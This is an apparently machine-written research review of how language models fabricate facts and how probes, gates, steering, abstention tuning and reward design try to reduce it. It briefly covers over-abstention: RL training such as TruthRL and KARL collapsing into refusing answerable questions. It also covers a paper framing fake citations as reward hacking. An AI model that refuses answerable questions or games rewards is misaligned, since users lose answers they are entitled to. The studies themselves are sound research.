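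The gate reduced the number of correct answers lost, though in Gemma by only one answer out of 644. A fairer comparison is with steering every question more weakly, so that it loses as many correct answers as the gate does. This weaker steering caught 25 points of the uncertain errors in Llama, 12 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma, less than the gate caught in each model. Sadeghi and Becker had set a stricter test in advance, which required the gate to keep at least 80% of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers, and the gate passed only in Qwen. A simpler gate based on the spread of probability over the first word passed in Llama but not in the other two, so a probe is not always the better choice.

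Steering can make a model withhold an answer, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters along a direction that separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions. They tried six steering strengths, and none corrected any of the wrong answers. They steered at only one layer and position and counted corrections rather than abstentions, so their result doesn't conflict with Brzezinka's.

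Models show a similar split between what they register and what they write when solving mathematics problems. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained one probe to predict whether a problem can be solved and another to predict whether the model will say so. The two probes' directions had cosine similarities of 0.26 to 0.65, and invented solutions differed from abstentions mainly along the second direction. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering without a gate raised abstention on solvable problems from 1% to between 60% and 80%. Steering only at tokens where the first probe indicated an unsolvable problem prevented most of this increase. The same steering had no effect on abstention in Gemma or Llama.

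### Withholding the answer before the model writes it

A gate leaves the model's activations unchanged. Brzezinka tested one in the largest model of each of his four families, with 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities per model. He trained the familiarity probe on other names and read its score before the model wrote anything. He compared it with several detectors that need a finished answer. The strongest was semantic entropy, which samples five answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests the model is guessing.

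The probe separated real from invented entities better than the best answer-based detector in every model, by 0.14 to 0.30 AUROC. Predicting whether an answer about a real entity would be wrong was harder. The probe scored 0.76 in Bielik-11B and 0.72 in PLLuM-12B, below semantic entropy's 0.81 and 0.78. It scored higher than semantic entropy in Qwen3-14B, 0.91 to 0.81, but that model gave correct answers about only seven entities.

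To compare them as gates, Brzezinka ranked the entities from most to least trusted and calculated

AURC = average over k of (share of wrong answers among the k most trusted entities)

which is the area under the risk-coverage curve. A lower value is better. For example, if the answers to four ranked questions are right, wrong, right and wrong, the error shares are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the AURC is 0.33.

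| Gate | Available | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity probe | Before answering | 0.701 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Dispersion of activity | Before answering | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.852 |
| Spread over the first word | Before answering | 0.722 | 0.985 | 0.886 |
| Semantic entropy | After five answers | 0.697 | 0.944 | 0.811 |
| No gate (share of wrong answers) | | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.922 |

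These values look poor partly because the models got many questions wrong. Qwen3-14B answered correctly for seven of 320 entities, so even a perfect ranking would give an AURC of about 0.90. For Bielik-11B, a perfect ranking would give about 0.55, so the probe achieves roughly half of the possible improvement.

Averaged over all four families, every answer-based detector had a better AURC than the probe. This result depends on Gemma-4, because the judge counted most of its abstentions as correct. Across the other three models, the probe averages 0.825, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the other answer-based detectors. When Gemma-4 did answer, it was wrong 90% of the time, and no gate could reliably pick out the correct answers.

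The probe's main advantage is that it works before the model answers. It needs one pass over the question, so a system can search the web instead of letting the model guess. Answer-based detectors can only reject what the model has already written. Roy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In the five models they tested with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did, but that probability isn't available until the model has answered.

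A gate based on familiarity also needs a carefully chosen threshold. Brzezinka trained the probe to recognise real entities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right. When he compared the scores with answer errors, the scores were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average, and he had to recalibrate them. AURC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers a particular threshold would withhold. Any familiarity gate would withhold most answers about obscure entities, including the correct ones, and let through errors about famous people.

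### Checking names as the model writes them

A score based on the name in the question is the same whether the model answers "Victoria" or "Brisbane", so a detector has to examine the answer to catch the wrong one. This matters more in long replies, where a model may get someone's career right and invent an award in the next sentence.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to check each name, date and citation as a model writes it. They first had several models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. Each probe has the same form as a familiarity probe but scores every token.

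An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits might be wrong. A second version of the probe also trains small additions to the model's weights, called LoRA adapters, to make fabrications easier to detect. These can change what the model writes, so a penalty during training keeps the change small.

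The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers. The last column shows the share of fabricated entities each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of supported entities.

| Method | AUROC | Fabrications caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

Suppose a reply names 20 entities and the model invented five of them. At these rates, the best probe would flag three or four of the inventions and wrongly flag one or two of the 15 supported entities. The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the unchanged entities.

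Probes trained on short trivia answers did worse on long ones by about 0.10 AUROC. However, a probe with adapters trained on a model's own answers usually detected fabrications in another model's text almost as well, within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. This suggests that these probes don't depend on a signal found only in the model that made the error. A model can also register that a detail is implausible or unfamiliar when reading text it didn't write. Larger models were better detectors, perhaps because they have learned more facts to check the text against.

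Later work keeps this token-by-token approach. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token with a detector and measures how many of the flagged tokens are wrong. The system in *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends and another to detect whether the model invented it. Further probes check whether a correction or retraction fixed the problem.

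Obeso and colleagues also used their detector as a gate that stopped an answer and replaced it with an abstention when any token's score passed a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the gate, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, or at most 24 correct answers per 100 questions. A stricter threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. That would leave at most about 12 correct answers per 100 questions, and they consider the method impractical for real use.

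## Training a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge

Unlike gates and steering, which act on a finished model, training changes what the model tends to write. It could produce a model that names a birthplace for a cyclist covered in its training data and writes "I don't know" for one who isn't. But rewarding abstention may just make the model abstain more often on everything, which also reduces fabrication and requires no information about what the model knows.

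### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; later version in *Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that fabrication survives training because most tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing Allan Peiper's birthplace correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns 0. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that random guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, while on open questions the model needs some information to have a chance of being right. For Peiper's birthplace, an Australian-sounding name is enough information to give the model that chance.

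If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

More generally, if an error costs k points and the answer has a probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%. For a threshold of t, an examiner deducts k points, where k = t / (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Value of a 10% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
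| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Penalizing errors can also change which model scores higher. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on plain accuracy, but Carbon leads about 54 to 46 if a point is deducted for each error.

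Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a fabrication. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the popular tests and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. They argue that a separate test for fabrication would have little influence as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

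The incentive argument explains only why fabrication persists, and Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that mentions it. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A pretraining origin fits the behavior of the Pythia models, which invented details although nobody had trained them to do well on tests.

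### How well the argument holds up

*KARL* (2026) reports experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the model became more accurate but stopped abstaining.

Overconfidence may also come from preference optimisation, a training stage that uses comparisons between replies and rewards the preferred ones rather than test scores. Moon (2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Between supervised fine-tuning, which uses example replies, and preference optimisation, the probability the models gave to their chosen option on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed.

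*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication both to the model's inability to retrieve the fact and to training that rewards it for not abstaining, but don't separate the two causes experimentally. The paper proposes comparing obscure real items with unanswerable ones, because a model can recall about equally little in both cases but the honest answer differs.

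Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument altogether. They claim that no reward could teach a transformer when to decline, because it has no internal state corresponding to knowledge or ignorance and has to keep producing text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

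The evidence here is against Ackermann and Emanuilov. An abstention is text like any other answer, and a model's activations do separate familiar from unfamiliar names. Their own experiments used an external program that checks claims against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. Its success shows that such a program can prevent false answers, but it doesn't show that training can't reduce them. They are right on the narrower point that a reward can only teach a model to use information it has. When an error comes from an association, such as giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, the model may have little internal sign of the error for a penalty to work on.

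### Stating the penalty in the prompt

An existing model might abstain at the right times if told the scoring rule. Moon tested this with 12 versions of the four open models and a few larger ones. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold t. In some runs, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on 500 short questions.

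| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.5 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

The extra line in the prompt greatly increased abstention, but the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, the average model abstained slightly less when the penalty for errors was higher. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that changing the prompt raised abstention by 34.5 points. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model has compared its confidence with a threshold.

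Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure, because the models mostly ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely an answer was to be correct. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in the later version of the Kalai paper, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence helped predict whether it would abstain. But when it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold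 of about 67%, so it abstained more readily than the rule required.

These results show that most of these models haven't already learned to follow such a rule. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose proposal is meant to change what developers train for.

### What unfamiliar training examples teach

Fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions and varied the share of questions whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it fabricated more on other questions. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise.

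In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why models invent details about unfamiliar entities. Suppose the training set contains the birthplaces of a hundred cyclists the model knows nothing about. At first the model can't tell which cyclist comes from which town, so it reduces its training error fastest by giving each town a probability close to its frequency in the set. It thus learns to answer questions about unfamiliar cyclists with a plausible town. If the developer labels those questions "I don't know" instead, the model learns by the same process to abstain by default when a name is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues found that as questions became less familiar, the replies moved towards whatever the unfamiliar training examples had taught.

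The result doesn't identify which signal the model uses to distinguish these questions from the rest. The familiarity signal is an obvious candidate, but unfamiliar questions also tend to have unusual names and obscure topics, and a model could learn to abstain based on those features alone.

### Relabelling questions "I don't know"

Abstention tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. In R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, the developer first asks the model a large set of questions and compares its answers with reference answers. The developer treats the questions the model answers correctly as known and keeps their reference answers. The developer treats the rest as unknown and replaces their reference answers with "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on both groups.

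The weak point is labelling which questions the model can answer. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, and an 80% chance on each of another 1,000. If the developer samples one answer per question, about 100 questions in the first group will be labelled known because of lucky guesses, and about 200 in the second will be labelled unknown because of slips. Scoring adds more errors because a valid answer may be missing from the reference list, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. The model is then trained to answer some questions and abstain on others that it can hardly tell apart.

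Label noise can cause over-abstention because the training reply is the same for all unknown questions but differs from one known question to the next. Suppose 40% of a group of ambiguous questions are labeled "I don't know", and the model learns to give that reply a probability of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is spread over all the possible answers. If the most probable answer gets 0.35, software that picks the most probable reply will abstain on every question in the group, although 60% of them were labeled with an answer.

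A stricter version of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions on which all ten are right or all ten are wrong. With the figures above, it would keep about 350 of the first thousand questions as unknown (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and about 107 of the second thousand as known (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Almost none of these labels would be wrong, but most of the data would be discarded.

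The mixture of labels also controls how willing the tuned model is to answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labelled with answers rather than "I don't know". A larger share raised the proportions of both correct and wrong answers. A developer can therefore lower a model's fabrication rate by adding more "I don't know" labels, without making it any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

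### Using a probe to choose the examples

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe (short for "geometric denoising"), uses the model's activations to decide which questions to train on. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and record which it gets right.
2. Train a probe to predict this from the activation x in the last layer, at the last token of the question.
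3. Apply the probe to the other training questions, and calculate how far each activation lies from the boundary between predicted successes and failures: distance = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖. A positive distance predicts a right answer and a negative one a wrong answer.
4. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. Use the reference answer where the distance is positive and "I don't know" where it is negative, and fine-tune the model on them.

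A variant reads the activation after the model has written an answer. In both versions, the labels in the last step come from the probe rather than the model's performance. If the probe wrongly predicts success, the model trains on a fact it doesn't know, which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues warned about. Such errors should be rare far from the boundary, but the probe's AUROC fell below 0.6 close to it.

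The table gives a combined score out of 100, which is high only if the tuned model still answers the questions the original model got right and abstains on those it got wrong. Probe-Tuning uses the probe's labels but doesn't select the farthest questions.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
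| Llama 3 8B, Probe-Tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Probe-Tuning | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe improves on R-Tuning everywhere, by 3 to 5 points in Llama and by 0.5 to 3 in Qwen. The choice of training questions matters, since Qwen's TriviaQA score fell from 77.6 to 73.2 when An and colleagues trained it on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary. However, the ten-answer version of R-Tuning, which doesn't use activations, scored 76.2, so nearly half of GeoDe's gain over ordinary R-Tuning may come from leaving out ambiguous questions.

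The results are less favourable when the model also receives a passage containing the answer. The original Qwen3-8B answered 71.2% of these questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After GeoDe, the figures were 51.5% and 9.2%, so the model lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, its score barely changes, from 42.4 to 42.3. Probe-Tuning, with 67.3% correct and 13.0% wrong, would score 54.3. GeoDe would compare better under a heavier penalty. At three points per error, its variant that reads the finished answer roughly ties with Probe-Tuning.

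On questions about synthetic entities, Qwen abstained 94.5% of the time with GeoDe and 78.2% with R-Tuning. This test is the closest to asking about unfamiliar names, but all its questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. Qwen abstained less often on questions that involve real-world concepts and contain false assumptions. An and colleagues suggest that familiar entities create an illusion of knowledge, as Andrej Karpathy's name seems to have done in Claude.

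GeoDe uses a probe of the model's internal signal only to choose the training examples, so the tuned model's decisions may not depend on that signal. Because the labels follow the probe's direction, the model can easily use that direction. But it could instead learn another feature that separates the same questions, and the scores would look similar.

Developers can also keep the ambiguous questions and train the model to hedge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers per question, measured how often each answer was consistent with the others, and added a matching phrase such as "very likely" or "unlikely". On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency and 1 means a perfect match, OLMo 2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The added phrases reflect how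 consistent the model's own answers are, so a model that repeats the same invented birthplace ten times would learn to call it certain.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without "I don't know" labels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common design that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring rule. Under it, the best policy is to answer when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than λ / (1 + λ). TruthRL (2025) sets λ to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%.

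Training may not produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. TruthRL samples a group of replies to each question and makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose that six of eight replies are wrong, scoring −1 each, and two are abstentions, scoring 0. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions are 0.75 above it and the wrong answers 0.25 below. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining, and such groups are common early on. Once all eight replies are abstentions, they all score the average, and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

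*KARL* reports this kind of collapse into excessive abstention. Training usually also penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which might be expected to pull it back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that this pull can also vanish, and presents its result as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Other designs vary the reward by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, estimates the model's chance of success on each question and rewards abstention more when that chance is low.

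### Better answers or better abstentions?

The strongest comparison of these methods comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. A trained model may make fewer errors because it abstains on the right questions, or because training improved its answers. To separate these effects, they write the error rate among answered questions as

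r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

where r₀ is the original model's error rate and c is the share of questions answered. A is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before it is trained to abstain. After training, it abstains on 20 questions, including 15 of those 40. This leaves 25 errors in 80 answers, or 31%. If training also corrects a net four answers, the error rate falls to 26%, but the drop from 31% isn't due to abstaining.

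Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with its starting model on three sets of factual questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added an external gate that withheld some of the starting model's answers, and set it to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. When the gate used semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree, the starting model got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong, compared with 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on. TruthRL's remaining advantage, which averaged about 5 percentage points, came from better answers.

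They then trained the same starting models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and added a gate based on a probe. The table gives the average error rate on the questions each system answered. Within each row, all three systems answer the same share of questions.

| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Starting model with semantic-entropy gate | Trained for accuracy, with probe gate |
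| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

UCPO, a 2026 method, varies the value of abstention during training to prevent collapse. Both R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a gate based on agreement among the starting model's own answers, so that agreement contained information about the model's errors that the trained models' abstentions did not reflect. Combining accuracy training with a probe did slightly better on average than TruthRL, but the advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

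A gate also makes it easy to choose how often the system answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstention gives effective control over the trade-off between answering and abstaining. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

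Training Llama for accuracy often made its output probabilities and the agreement between its answers less informative about errors, but a newly fitted probe detected errors about as well as before. So training can weaken the link between what a model registers and what it writes without removing the information from its activations.

### Does the model use its own knowledge?

A higher abstention rate and a better choice of when to abstain are easy to tell apart in principle. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks, borrows a measure from signal detection theory:

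d′ = z(abstention rate when it should abstain) − z(abstention rate when it should act)

where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. Suppose training raises abstention on unknown questions from 50% to 84%, and on known ones from 16% to 50%. In both cases d′ is about 1, so the model has become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

A rise in d′ still wouldn't show that a model uses information about its own knowledge, because it may have learned which questions are difficult for language models in general. Moon tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using labels based on the model's own estimated chance of being right. Moon trained another copy on labels from a different model. If the tuned model relied on what it knew, training on its own labels should have made it better at choosing when to answer than training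 on the other model's labels, but it didn't. Moon concludes that the model had learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge.

The learned abstention was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the tuned model answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. If the model's knowledge had determined when it answered, a request for brevity shouldn't have had such a large effect.

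The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. The model made slightly better choices when trained on its own labels than on another model's, by 0.020 points per question, though this result comes from one training run and 500 questions. At least some models may therefore be able to learn from information specific to them.

Most obscure people are unfamiliar to every model, so a model usually gives the same reply whether it relies on a general sense of difficulty or a real familiarity signal. Names familiar to one model but not another are more informative. Brzezinka's Polish athletes would work well because many are familiar to Bielik but not to Gemma-4. An experimenter could tune one copy of Gemma-4 on its own labels and another on Bielik's, then compare the copies on new athletes whose Gemma-4 and Bielik labels differ.

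Running Che and Li's interchange tests before and after tuning would test the mechanism more directly. If training had made the model use the familiarity signal, copying that signal's value from an unknown name into a prompt about a known one should reproduce a larger share of the difference in abstention between the two names than it did before tuning. If training had only made the model more cautious, abstention would rise for both names, but copying the value would not reproduce a larger share of the difference.

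## Giving a more general answer instead of abstaining

Most methods for reducing fabrication let a model either give its usual answer or abstain. A less specific answer, such as "Australia" for Allan Peiper's birthplace, would still rule out most of the world.

Whether a general answer is worth giving depends on its probability of being right (p), its value when right (v) and the cost of an error (c):

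expected score = p × v − (1 − p) × c

The table applies this to an unfamiliar cyclist's birthplace. All the figures are invented, and an error loses 0.5 points. The last column shows exact-match scoring, which gives one point for the right town and nothing for anything else.

| Answer | Probability of being right | Value when right | Expected score | Expected exact-match score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
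| Town | 0.04 | 1 | −0.44 | 0.04 |
| Region | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Country | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Abstention | | | 0 | 0 |

Only answering with the country has a positive expected score. Under exact-match scoring, however, only the correct town earns credit, so a model does better by guessing a town, even though the guess is wrong 96% of the time.

Answering scores better than abstaining when p is greater than c / (v + c). With these figures, the threshold is 33% for the town, 45% for the region and 56% for the country. The threshold is higher for a more general answer because a correct one scores less. If the penalty for an error, c, rose to 1, naming the country would score −0.02 and the model should abstain. For a familiar cyclist whose town the model gets right 90% of the time, naming the town scores 0.85 under the original scoring, more than naming any country could.

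### Accepting answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a scoring method of this kind, GRANOLA QA, in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. It pairs each question with a list of correct answers, from specific to general. If the question is who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the list runs from "Alistair MacLean" to "a Scottish novelist" and then "a novelist". More general correct answers score lower. Errors and abstentions both score zero, so a model never gains by abstaining.

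They also introduced DRAG, a way to produce general answers. The model answers the same question several times, then combines the results into the most specific answer consistent with all of them. If it names Hamburg twice, Bonn once and Berlin once as a birthplace, the combined answer should be "Germany". DRAG needs only the model's written answers, not its activations, but it requires many samples for every question.

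### Rewriting uncertain claims

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some well supported and others invented. Abstaining from the whole biography would waste the good ones. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, introduce selective abstraction, which edits a finished answer claim by claim:

1. The model splits its answer into short claims, each stating one fact about one entity.
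2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of more general versions and scores those too. "Born in Warsaw" might become "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
4. Software keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model turns the remaining claims back into continuous text.

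The scores are numbers that the model writes when asked, so the method does not read activations. For gpt-oss-120b, they separated correct claims from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. The prompt also includes an instruction that a more general claim should score higher. The instruction is logically sound, but because of it, a higher score for "born in Europe" is not independent evidence that the model knows the continent.

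To compare rewriting with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a general claim keeps. They used the number of entities that fit it:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "is a person", carries zero. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Wikidata is incomplete, and only about half of the values in a sample of 500 came within 0.05 of estimates based on web searches.

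Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that the edited answer keeps. Risk is the share of remaining claims that an automated checker can't support from Wikipedia. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, which gives a risk-coverage curve. The table shows the area under this curve (AURC) multiplied by 100, where lower is again better. This AURC averages risk over retained information, while Brzezinka's averages it over the number of entities answered.

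| Model | Biographies: deleting claims | Biographies: rewriting claims | LongFact: deleting claims | LongFact: rewriting claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

The biographies come from 183 FactScore prompts, and the other results come from 76 LongFact prompts on subjects such as astronomy. Rewriting beat deletion in all ten comparisons, lowering AURC by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The graded series of versions matters less, since selective abstraction led by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact when compared with letting the model revise each uncertain claim as it saw fit.

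Instructing models in advance to match their level of detail to their uncertainty was less effective than selective abstraction. At the same coverage, the share of unsupported claims was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. Adding a numerical confidence threshold to these prompts had no consistent effect in the two models tested, and stated thresholds also had little effect in Moon's experiments.

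Selective abstraction is slow and can leave many errors. On ten biographies, it raised gpt-oss-20b's average response time from 8.5 to 80 seconds. At a threshold of 80, the share of unsupported claims fell from 92% to 64%, but the answers kept only 36% of their information.

### How often a general version helps

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, tested a similar method that judges claims by external evidence instead of the model's stated confidence. Each claim has a single, more general version, and software keeps the original claim, replaces it with the general version or omits it. A supported original scores 1 point, a supported general version 0.6, an omission 0 and any unsupported claim -1. They used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts.

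| Method | Claims kept | Share supported | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete uncertain claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Generalise, with fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Generalise, with calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Generalise, with perfect information about support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

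Calibration means choosing the thresholds on separate prompts to maximise the score while limiting unsupported claims. The calibrated version beats deletion by only 0.011 points per claim. Judging by the published figures, it replaced only about 260 of the 11,705 claims with general versions, so there was little room for a larger gain.

The original answers contained about 900 unsupported claims. Even with perfect information, the method could have replaced only about 250 of these with a supported, more general version. It would have had to omit the other 650 because their general versions were unsupported too. With a longer series of versions, it might have been able to replace more of them.

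The fixed thresholds have the opposite problem. They made about 2,100 claims more general, but only 900 claims were unsupported to begin with, so most of those 2,100 must have already been supported.

### Training a model to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh trained models to write at a suitable level of detail from the start, rather than editing the answer afterward. They used dates and places of birth and death for 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of its most important biographies.

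Each model's training targets came from its own answers, without using the correct dates. The model answered every question 20 times, and the target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers agreed on. Asked when the film director David Lean died, Gemma gave different days but said April 1991 all 20 times, so the target was "April 1991". If no value appeared in at least 16 answers, the target was "I don't know".

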